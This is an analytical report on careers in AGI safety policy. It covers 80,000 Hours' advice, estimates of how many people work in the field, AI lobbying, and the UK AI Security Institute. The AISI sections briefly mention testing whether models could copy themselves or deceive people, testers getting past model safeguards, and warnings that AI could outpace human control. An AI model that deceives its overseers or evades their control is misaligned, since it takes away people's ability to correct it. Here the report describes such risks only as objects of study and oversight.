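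80,000 Hours recommended the path anyway because it was comparing careers by expected value, which is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probability. Suppose 200 people enter government, 199 achieve nothing, and one does 1,000 units of good. The average is 5 units per person, so someone who wants to do as much good as possible on average should prefer this path to a job that reliably produces one unit, even though they will almost certainly achieve nothing in government.

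The result depends heavily on how large the rare success would be and how likely it is. 80,000 Hours puts no number on either. It lists roughly five conditions for a large impact. If they are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is about 3%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 0.03%, a hundred times smaller. Nobody has good evidence for whether 50% or 20% is closer for a condition such as AI having critical junctures. So the argument only works if the stakes are high enough to make even a very small chance worth taking. People who think AGI could cause human extinction tend to believe they are.

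Influence must also do more good than harm. If a second entrant in the example makes a mistake that does 1,000 units of damage, the average falls to zero. Raising the stakes doesn't help if it makes mistakes proportionally worse. 80,000 Hours warned that some kinds of government involvement could intensify a race, and admitted that it did not know how much better someone concerned about AI's long-term effects would decide than a talented official without that concern. This seems to be the most important unknown in the argument, because it determines whether placing such people has any benefit.

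Sending more people reduces some of these risks but not others. If 200 people enter government and each has an independent 10% chance of reaching a senior post, at least one almost certainly will. But if AI has no critical junctures, or if nobody can tell which policies help, all 200 will fail for the same reason.

Although 80,000 Hours recommended government work, it generally preferred a policy job at a company such as DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI to an equally senior one in Washington. Someone at a company would be closer to the technology, share decisions with fewer senior people, and probably find it fairly easy to move into government later.

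This objection has weakened, though that doesn't make success in Washington any more likely. The August 2024 update of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It notes that most jobs at these companies speed up the development of powerful AI, and that colleagues and high pay can gradually change what a person believes. Governments may also be wary of applicants who still have a financial stake in a company, so the later move into government may be harder than it looked.

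### Whether industry will close the window

The career argument gives few reasons why waiting would be harmful. Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, gives a more definite one in *Regulating AI* (2025). He observes that policymakers often learn what harm a technology does only once people use it widely. Wide use also makes the industry bigger and more politically powerful, so by the time policymakers know which rule they want, the companies may be strong enough to block it.

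Collingridge had described a similar dilemma, in which a technology becomes hard to change because so much depends on it. For Callander, the obstacle is an organised interest group. Its power depends on its money, public sympathy for it, and the number and location of the votes it can deliver through its staff and suppliers. A rich industry with few workers and a poor reputation may therefore be weaker than its market value suggests.

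The first companies in the market also gain political influence before their rivals do. If a rival threatens to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers who foresee this have a reason to copy the established approach, which leaves alternatives unexplored. If the established approach turned out to be hard to make safe, the lobbying and the lack of developed alternatives could make it much harder to switch.

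Callander proposes two ways to stop market power from turning into political power. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong enough to choose a friendly regulator. Rules that require a supermajority to pass laws would help protect the agency from pressure, although companies might still capture it. Alternatively, regulators could separate the parts of the industry with the most money from those with many workers and a popular message.

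All this supports the urgency of the 2019 advice, but not its emphasis on individuals. An official who understands AGI can't do much against a powerful industry without an agency that has its own authority. Callander does think it matters who staffs that agency, and asks whether lawyers, economists, social theorists or people with technical training should run it. On this account, the best time for a knowledgeable person to enter government may be while Congress is designing the agency, well before it has any rules to enforce.

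The chapter is a short piece of theory and doesn't test its claims. In *Political Economy and Artificial Intelligence*, the volume's editors, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, list the effect of early regulatory decisions on later lobbying among the questions that still need empirical work.

The congressional elections of November 2026 offered some early evidence. White (2026) reported the morning after, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, that crypto and AI companies had spent $250 million on them. The side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. Across those twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The totals combine two industries, so they show only roughly how AI companies did. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, points to voters' anger about data centres,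 which fits Callander's point that an industry needs public sympathy as well as money.

The primaries were less encouraging for supporters of regulation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The two largest networks of AI campaign groups spent $21.3 million on the race, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That sum includes spending for and against Bores, so it doesn't show that the industry bought the result. Companies can also influence Congress through lobbying, which election results don't measure. Still, policymakers had clearly not lost control by the end of 2026, and the industry's money had less effect than one might expect from Callander's argument.

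### How the advice changed

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published a new guide, mainly about where in the policy world to work. The biggest change was in its advice on timing. In 2023 it had still recommended law degrees from Yale or Harvard to people entering government, but it now advised readers who expected the most important decisions within three to five years to choose shorter or part-time master's degrees over law degrees and doctorates. For a quick way in, it suggested fellowships or congressional offices, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. 80,000 Hours thought people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. It still advised most people to build general skills and contacts first, unless they were highly confident that AGI was fairly likely by 2027.

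The 2025 guide also recommended state governments, which the earlier article had barely considered. States often pass laws faster than Congress, and their small staffs have less technical expertise, so one capable hire may make more difference. However, Congress can override state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on some state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. The vote is weak evidence that industry did not yet dominate Congress on this subject.

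In 2026 the emphasis moved to carrying out policies. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that a lack of good ideas is often a smaller obstacle than getting the details right, drafting language that holds up and managing disputes between agencies. Its example is the opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. An AI law could fail in the same way if the danger changes after it passes. This is a good argument for having competent people in agencies as well as in Congress, but it also means an early law may do less than its supporters hope.

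The 2026 review is more optimistic about junior staff, who can have a lot of influence because decision-makers defer to experts. But it advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion takes so long. It also puts more emphasis on the risk of doing harm, which it considers higher than in most other AI governance careers. For instance, an official might tie AI safety to one political camp, or reassure people that someone is managing a risk when nobody is. Many jobs are also partisan, so a person's chances depend on which party is in power.

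80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* now gives an example of early preparation that proved useful. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were interested. Its researchers later testified to Congress on the subject, and its founding director became an adviser to the president. This is only one success, and the same review reports warnings from several experts that much research on AI governance may turn out to be useless.

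Another 2026 page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, urges people who already hold public office or work at an AI company to use their influence now. Its reason is that opinion on AI does not yet follow party lines and established interest groups have little influence on it, which may not last. In 2019, by contrast, Bowerman asked people to prepare for roles that might matter one day. Neither the 2025 guide nor the 2026 review repeats the estimate of 20 posts and 200 entrants or offers a new target.

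## How many people work on AGI safety policy

The number of people working on AGI safety policy ranges from under a hundred to several thousand, depending on whom one includes. No government publishes a count of its officials who work on AGI safety. The usual figures come from a few individuals who went through organisations' websites and estimated how many staff worked on the subject. 80,000 Hours wanted about 200 people to start careers in US government, but did not say how many were already there.

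### McAleese's counts

In 2022, Stephen McAleese, who writes on forums popular with AI safety researchers, made a widely used count of researchers trying to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He listed the organisations working on this and estimated how many full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers each one had, counting two half-time staff as one. His total was about 300 technical researchers, who study how to make AI systems safe, and about 100 non-technical ones, who mostly study governance and policy. A few months later, 80,000 Hours estimated a similar total of around 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About a quarter of the 400 worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both estimates probably relied on much the same public information.

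The non-technical figure was uncertain from the start, because the field is so small that a handful of decisions about whom to count can nearly halve the total. McAleese first put it at 93, and a commenter who went through his list argued for about 55. McAleese accepted some of the corrections. For example, he cut the forecasting group Epoch AI from ten researchers to four and dropped two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers. But he kept ten for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), although the commenter had heard that well under ten people there focused on safety.

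In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had grown to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. He found organisations using Google searches and an AI research tool, then checked each one's website, team page, LinkedIn and recent publications before making what he called "an intuitive guess". Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he also guessed the fraction.

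The totals in his summary and tables differ slightly because he updated the summary but not all of the tables. The summary lists 604 technical FTEs, plus 25 at organisations he marks as closed. The rows of the technical table add up to the same 629, but the total printed beneath them is still 645, from the first version of the post, which listed Apart Research twice until a reader noticed. The summary has 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations, while the table still has the original 489 at 45. These differences of around 2% are small given that the totals are based on guesses.

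McAleese's figures for earlier years are much less reliable. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one researcher and grew steadily. In 2025 he instead used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so his estimates give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. A commenter remembered at most 30 people doing safety research anywhere in 2015. McAleese had estimated about 50 for that year, and agreed that this was too high.

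Another commenter noticed that the technical figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the old post to over 100 in the new one. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese kept discovering people he had overlooked, the 2025 figure might be too low by 50 to 100%. That is possible, but part of the rise came from the change of method, and that part is not evidence of how many people he missed.

Growth since 2022 is also hard to measure. An increase from 100 to 500 people in three years is about 71% a year, but McAleese's fitted curve gives roughly 30%, partly because it starts from inflated early figures. The two totals aren't quite comparable either, because he counted researchers in 2022 and added campaign groups and government bodies in 2025.

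The founding dates in his table help separate real growth from wider counting. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs, 195 are at organisations or programmes that began in 2023 or later, so they are clearly new. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only about 100 people. Some of those organisations grew, but he also counted them more generously. He counted four people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge in 2022, and 25 in 2025. Sean, a member of its staff, commented on the post that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the most advanced AI, which would mean about six people.

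Other readers thought the total was too low. Ben, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the ten McAleese had listed. He pointed out that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Plenty of academics do similar work without using the label, and the list included few Chinese groups. Readers also noticed that several policy organisations were missing, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese had never come across them and promised to add them. Ben expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. That is probably right for technical research, but it is less clear for policy, because many groups work on AI governance without any particular interest in AGI.

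### The people inside government

Three of the bodies in McAleese's tables belong to governments in the UK, the EU and the US:

| Body | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | none listed | 50 |
| US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | none listed | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 85 |

The three government bodies together have 135 FTEs, or about 12% of the field's roughly 1,100. All three date from 2023 or later, and they account for 85 of the 195 non-technical FTEs at new organisations, or over two-fifths. Two Chinese bodies with 15 FTEs between them might also count as government, depending on how close to the state an organisation has to be, which would raise the government total to 150.

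The figure of 135 comes from McAleese's guesses about who works on AI safety, not from official staffing figures. It also leaves out most of government. McAleese searched for organisations devoted to AI safety, a method that will almost never find an official who works on it inside a larger department. His tables have no row for the White House, Congress, defence ministries, intelligence agencies or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees chip exports.

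Bowerman's 20 senior posts would mostly be in offices like these, so we can't tell from McAleese's count whether informed people hold them. The count does show that three new bodies had hired a modest number of people, mostly to test models or supervise companies.

### Who counts as working on AGI safety

The same data can support very different claims about scarcity:

| Who counts | Approximate size |
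|---|---|
| Non-technical staff at the three government bodies | 85 FTEs |
| All AI safety staff at those bodies | 135 FTEs |
| Non-technical staff everywhere else | 415 FTEs |
| All non-technical staff | 500 FTEs |
| Technical and non-technical staff | 1,100 FTEs |
| People working on major AI risks, as guessed by 80,000 Hours | A few thousand people |

The last row comes from 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, which treats McAleese's 1,100 as a likely undercount for the reason Ben gave. It adds that not all of the few thousand people focus on AI systems that seek power. The number would be smaller if AGI safety meant only that risk, and larger if it included terrorists misusing AI.

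Of these figures, 500 is the most relevant to this report's question, but it could easily be too high. It includes 15 FTEs at the Ada Lovelace Institute and 15 at the AI Now Institute, both of which work on AI's effects on society much more broadly. Sean suspected that Ada had the same problem as the Leverhulme Centre. If only a quarter of the work at Ada and AI Now is relevant, the total falls to about 478, so it would take many such corrections to change the overall estimate much.

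Counts of company staff vary even more. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated that the people keeping AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *AI safety 373 people*, an anonymous commentary on the column, Olson counted 373 people, or 3.4% of the companies' staff, but did not define a safety role. The commentary cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI, while McAleese's figure for the company is 25, including both technical and governance staff. People who moderate content or test products for ordinary misuse could account for most of the gap.

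No careful headcount for 2026 seems to exist. In April 2026, someone who gathered the published material on AI safety hiring found no reliable figure for the year and very little on what governance organisations needed. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* informally puts the number of safety researchers at 1,000 to 2,000, based on several conversations, but gives no number for governance or advocacy. The 2025 figures are therefore the best available, though the numbers have certainly changed since then through hiring and departures.

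### Green-Lowe's count of US researchers and advocates

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, made a narrower count of how many people in US AI governance wrote research and how many tried to persuade politicians directly. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He described the results as approximate.

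Green-Lowe worked from public websites and LinkedIn. He counted analysts and fellows as researchers, and staff in jobs such as government relations and communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He included only people who seemed to favour some kind of active AI governance, whether or not they cared about AGI. He left out government employees, because they are not supposed to campaign for particular policies, and most professors, because they mainly teach or do academic work.

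He left out the ten staff of his own group, who would have added to the number of advocates, because the group had been unable to raise money from most of the field's large funders and he expected its staff to lose their jobs. He also left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, who could have added to the number of researchers. He estimated that even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional advocate, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

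Green-Lowe was trying to convince funders to move money from research to advocacy, and nobody can easily check his list because he did not publish it. An error large enough to reverse the result still seems unlikely, because he would have had to misclassify about 73 of the 202.5 researchers just to make the two groups equal.

It is tempting to add his 258 people to McAleese's 1,100, but the counts overlap and have different boundaries:

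| | McAleese, 2025 | Green-Lowe, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Worldwide | Mostly US institutions |
| Subject | AI safety, with some broader groups | Any active AI governance |
| Government staff | Included | Excluded |
| Technical safety researchers | Included, in a separate table | Excluded |
| Epoch AI | 25 FTEs across both tables | Excluded |
| List of organisations | Published | Not published |

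A researcher at a Washington think tank could well be in both counts, and we can't remove the duplicates without Green-Lowe's list. We also can't find the number of people outside the United States by subtracting one count from the other. McAleese has no row for RAND, a large American research institute that published a 73-page paper on extinction risk from AI in 2025.

Green-Lowe and McAleese got different numbers even for the same organisations. Green-Lowe gave 32 full-time-equivalent research positions for the Centre for the Governance of AI and 12 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, two British groups he excluded from his count. McAleese gave 40 and 5. Some of the difference comes from definitions, but it suggests that a figure for a single organisation can easily be wrong by half.

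The two counts together suggest that people who study AI policy from outside government outnumber both those who lobby for it and those McAleese found inside government. Green-Lowe's figures don't show whether government is short of informed staff, because he excluded everyone who works there.

### What the next person adds

The case for joining a small field rests on diminishing returns. If equal percentage increases in the number of people *N* are worth the same, the total value *V* of their work grows with the logarithm of *N*:

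*V* = *k* ln *N*

Here *k* is a constant that reflects how important the problem is. The value of the next person is roughly the slope of this curve, *k*/*N*. That is about *k*/10 in a field of 10 people and *k*/135 in a field of 135, so joining the smaller field is worth about 13.5 times as much. The exact ratio for one whole extra person is 12.9, because the slope changes slightly as that person is added.

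Growing a field from 10 people to 20 adds as much value as growing it from 135 to 270, so a field can be valuable as a whole even when the next person adds little.

The example assumes that everyone is equally able and works on the same problem. Neither is true of the 135 people. An official in Brussels can't fill a vacancy in Washington, so it might be better to treat each government separately. McAleese's figures were 10 FTEs for the US centre and 75 for AISI, which would make the next American hire worth 7.5 times the next British one if *k* were the same in both countries. But *k* could be quite different, since the largest AI companies are American and the two bodies have different powers.

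Returns also diminish from the start in this model, which breaks down for the first person because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objected that a brilliant researcher might have almost no chance of solving the problem alone, while an organisation might succeed. In that case, a hundred times as many people could be worth far more than the six or seven doublings given by the logarithm. Something similar is probably true of a new government office, which needs lawyers, engineers and managers before it can do much.

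### Industry lobbyists and other comparisons

Whether 1,100 people is a small number depends on the comparison. 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. McAleese compared the field with large scientific projects, using figures he got from ChatGPT with web search. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, and the ITER fusion experiment has about 5,000 full-time-equivalent staff in total. He took this as a sign that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another commenter replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

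These comparisons are more useful for technical research than for policy. The genome researchers agreed on a goal and nobody was trying to stop them, whereas policy staff work among organised groups that want different things. The number of lobbyists is a better guide to how crowded the field is.

In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They work for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stronger AI regulation. They found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on these issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, because many lobbyists have several clients. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the 6,110 pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy groups were the clients in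 the rest.

The 3,570 figure counts every lobbyist who mentioned AI at least once in the year, and most of their time may go to other issues, so it is not a count of full-time staff. Still, these lobbyists would only have to spend 1.6% of their time on AI, or less than 40 minutes of a 40-hour week, to match Green-Lowe's 55.75 full-time advocates. They almost certainly spend much more.

But most of these AI lobbyists were probably not lobbying about AGI. The clients with the most AI lobbyists included Netflix, the American Hospital Association and Intuit, which makes tax software. Not all AI companies lobby against safety rules, either. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and AI safety standards were among its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in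 what those standards require.

AI lobbying continued to grow in 2026. Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that lobbyists earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter, 36% more than a year earlier. More than 100 organisations had hired AI lobbyists for the first time.

Competition of this kind can make returns diminish more slowly. Suppose a group's influence equals its share of all the people trying to persuade Congress, and it faces 3,570 opponents. If the group has 10 advocates, one more raises its share by about 0.028 percentage points. If it has 135, one more raises it by about 0.026 points. The next person therefore adds only 7% more influence in the smaller group than in the larger one, compared with 13.5 times as much under the logarithmic model. Real influence doesn't work like either formula, but a field that is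 much smaller than its opposition may be able to grow a great deal before extra people stop being useful.

The European figures are easier to compare because the EU's transparency register counts lobbyists in full-time equivalents. The technology industry had 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, according to research by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. That is almost 18 for each of the 50 people McAleese counted at the European AI Office. But the lobbyists cover every digital law, from privacy to competition, so only some of them deal with the AI Office. Comparing headcounts also doesn't reflect the legal authority that the Office's staff have and lobbyists lack.

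## The UK: from one researcher to an institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier AI, for dangerous abilities. It began in 2023 as a small taskforce, and within a year it had hired several people who had spent their careers on AGI safety. It still has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

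### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

The British government promised in 2021 to find out how much technical expertise it had. In 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new taskforce on frontier AI. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived in June, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher.

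That researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years of experience in the field. Other parts of the state, such as the intelligence agency GCHQ, may well have had people who knew the subject. But ministers were about to make decisions on frontier AI in the science department, so the shortage there was real.

Hogarth credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" much of what the UK was doing on frontier AI safety. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited Rajkumar as her adviser, and he helped Hogarth choose the first staff. Advocates of government careers hope for roughly this situation, with one informed person close to a minister when a new body is being set up. However, Hogarth was praising a colleague in a document meant to attract applicants ("We need more Nitarshans!"). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted a taskforce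 anyway, so it would probably have existed without Rajkumar, though perhaps with fewer researchers.

### Years of experience as a measure

Hogarth measured the taskforce's growth mainly by its members' combined years of work on frontier AI. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) reported a total of 150 years by the end of October. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 168 by the following February, along with the number of technical researchers. The later figures in the table come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and a speech by the AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

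| Date | Technical researchers | Combined frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |
| October 2026 | Over 100 "technical experts" | Not given |

The team's combined experience rose from 3 years to 50 in 11 weeks, an increase of about 17 times, but the baseline was one PhD student, so almost any hiring would have produced a large multiple. Between November and January the total rose by only 12%.

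The total also doesn't show how the experience was distributed. Ten researchers with five years each and five with ten years each both have 50 years in total, but the two teams would be good at different things. If the 168 years belonged to exactly the 23 researchers, the average was 7.3 years, but Hogarth didn't explain whom he included or what counted as frontier experience. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford, so if the total included all his years, it overstated how much work the government was getting. The team could also lose experience quickly. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher from Cambridge, went back to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the government had announced as a research director in October, had given up the role by February.

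A more serious problem is that a government needs more than experience in AI research. Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who became the taskforce's director, presumably added nothing to the total, yet Hogarth wrote that building the team of civil servants had been as important as building the technical one.

Still, the measure made some sense for the first few months. The department most obviously lacked people who had worked on large models, and hiring graduates would not have raised the figure much. By May 2024 Hogarth was reporting the number of researchers and what they had produced, which is a better guide to capacity.

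### How the government hired them

Sunak's backing made most of the rest possible. Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the science secretary, so he could take problems straight to Downing Street. Sunak also gave up Ilott, who had been running his domestic private office and had earlier led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. The first global AI safety summit, which the UK was due to host at Bletchley Park in November 2023, gave officials across government a deadline.

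Appointing an outsider as chair helped with recruitment, because Hogarth came from the technology industry and could speak to researchers as someone who had also just joined government. He joked that he was still learning how to "speak 'civil service'", and Ilott supplied the knowledge he lacked. The pairing was probably more useful than either man alone, because hiring researchers required both persuading them to apply and getting their contracts approved.

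The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but legally it was an ordinary part of the science department. The government had announced £100 million for it in April 2023. The department's most senior official answered for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and staff had to follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest. The taskforce therefore moved quickly without a new statute or an exemption from the usual rules.

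Pay was the obvious obstacle. Hogarth described the researchers as "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", given the money then flowing into AI. He did not publish salaries in that first report, and said people joined for the chance to change how society deals with the risks. As a recruiter, he had an interest in saying so, but the mission must have persuaded at least some of them, because a department under Treasury controls could hardly match what the leading AI companies offered. Others came from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, where the difference in pay was probably smaller.

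Each well-known recruit also seems to have made the next one easier to hire. In July 2023 a candidate told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving had led Google DeepMind's AGI-focused safety team and was known for debate, a proposed method for aligning AI systems more capable than people. Irving joined as a research director seven months later. By then, Jade Leung had arrived from OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, was on the advisory board.

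The taskforce brought in outside experts before it had hired everyone it needed. Siddarth and Huang joined temporarily, on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, which they had founded. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, worked with the taskforce on risks just beyond the abilities of existing models. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks. Hogarth had 11 partner organisations by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. These arrangements let a very small team begin work within weeks, although a partner's expertise can disappear when the contract ends.

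Researchers also needed computing power and access to AI models. Downing Street's data science team helped provide the computing infrastructure, and the taskforce supported work on Isambard-AI, a national computing resource at the University of Bristol. Sunak announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised deep access to their models. At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release.

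### What another government could copy

A determined government could copy most of this within a year. It could appoint an outside chair, pair that person with a senior official who knows the system, and have them report to the head of government. Secondments and part-time posts are cheap. AISI has also made Inspect, its software for testing AI systems, free for anyone to use, so a new institute would not have to write its own from scratch.

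A government can get more computing power and raise salaries if it is willing to spend the money, but the supply of people is harder to increase. The UK started hiring before most other governments, and a country that recruits from the same small group today has to compete with AISI as well as with AI companies. A prime minister's personal interest is also hard to arrange, and the next prime minister may not share it.

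Model access would be hardest to copy. According to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*, Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that it was "really, really unique" for the UK to see frontier models before release, and that only the United States had similar access. The companies had reasons to agree in 2023, because a prime minister was asking, a summit was weeks away, and the government was building a team that could do something useful with the models. A smaller country without such a team would have less to offer in return.

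### What it can do without legal powers

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. By early 2024 its researchers were looking at four things:

- whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon
- how a model affects individuals and society
- whether a model acting with little supervision could copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI
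- how easily people could get round its safeguards

They give the developer their findings, and the developer decides what to do about them.

The institute can do much of its other work without companies' permission. In April 2024 it tested models that were already public, and found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) could defeat their safeguards. It provided the staff for an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. It also advises ministers and helps to draft technical standards. The institute therefore depends on companies for only part of its work, but that part, testing models before release, is the most valuable because it offers the best chance to find a danger before customers or criminals do.

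The best-documented case of such a test affecting a government decision involves Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both before release. The minister said that because of the risks the models might pose, Mythos in particular, the government had advised British companies and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies and regulators about how to protect themselves. The minister was responding to criticism, and the government might have offered similar advice on the basis of Anthropic's own tests. But AISI gave it an early, independent source of information that it could not have had in 2021.

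In the same case, early information did not give the UK the power to stop the launch. A member of the Lords said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could have let people extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that the testing had taken place and described the advice, but did not dispute this account. The US government, by contrast, had used its legal powers to restrict the models, and at the time of the debate they were unavailable worldwide.

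Evidence that AISI has improved companies' safeguards is less specific. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* describes the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. AISI found that safeguards were improving and that government and companies were still working on them together, though its testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. Companies have their own commercial reasons to fix such flaws, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

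### A new name and more money

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. A written statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute*, linked understanding AI to defending democracy. The institute continued its research on loss of control, though people who care about AGI safety had some reason to worry that it would concentrate on hackers and terrorists. That October, Lloyd (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the institute's subjects included criminal misuse, cyber and chemical-biological risks, and risks from autonomous systems. In 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute was looking closely at alignment.

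By October 2026, Narayan put the number of technical experts at over a hundred, about three times as many as in May 2024. McAleese had estimated 50 technical staff for 2025, so either the institute grew very fast or his estimate was low.

That month HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. HM Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, so the annual amount is unknown. In the same package it promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At the value placed on those credits, the companies could contribute twice as much as the government, so reliance on the goodwill of AI companies now extends beyond AISI.

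AISI has outlasted the government that created it. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, publicly credited Sunak, from the rival party, with founding it. Its survival is decent evidence that an early institution can persist, though three years is a short test. AISI also has little legal protection, so a later government could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

Its leadership has been less stable. Leung was chief technology officer by May 2024, and later combined that job with a full-time role as the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 she gave up both for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce, and took a part-time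 fellowship at Stanford.

When one person holds two such jobs, technical findings can reach the prime minister intact, but a change in that person's circumstances can leave both jobs empty at once. The government had not named a new adviser when it announced Leung's move. Narayan, in a tribute to Leung, also mentioned an AI deal with Ukraine and the AI Growth Zones, so even a safety specialist at the top of government spent some of her time on other work.

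### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the institute published the next day at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that it might eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls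 for global action*).

Some of this rested on the institute's own measurements. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. With an eight-month doubling time, task length grows about 2.8 times in a year, compared with about 5.3 times for a five-month doubling time. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

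Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and announced a new AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four "guardrails" for the UK's 2027 G20 presidency: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for public benefit. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

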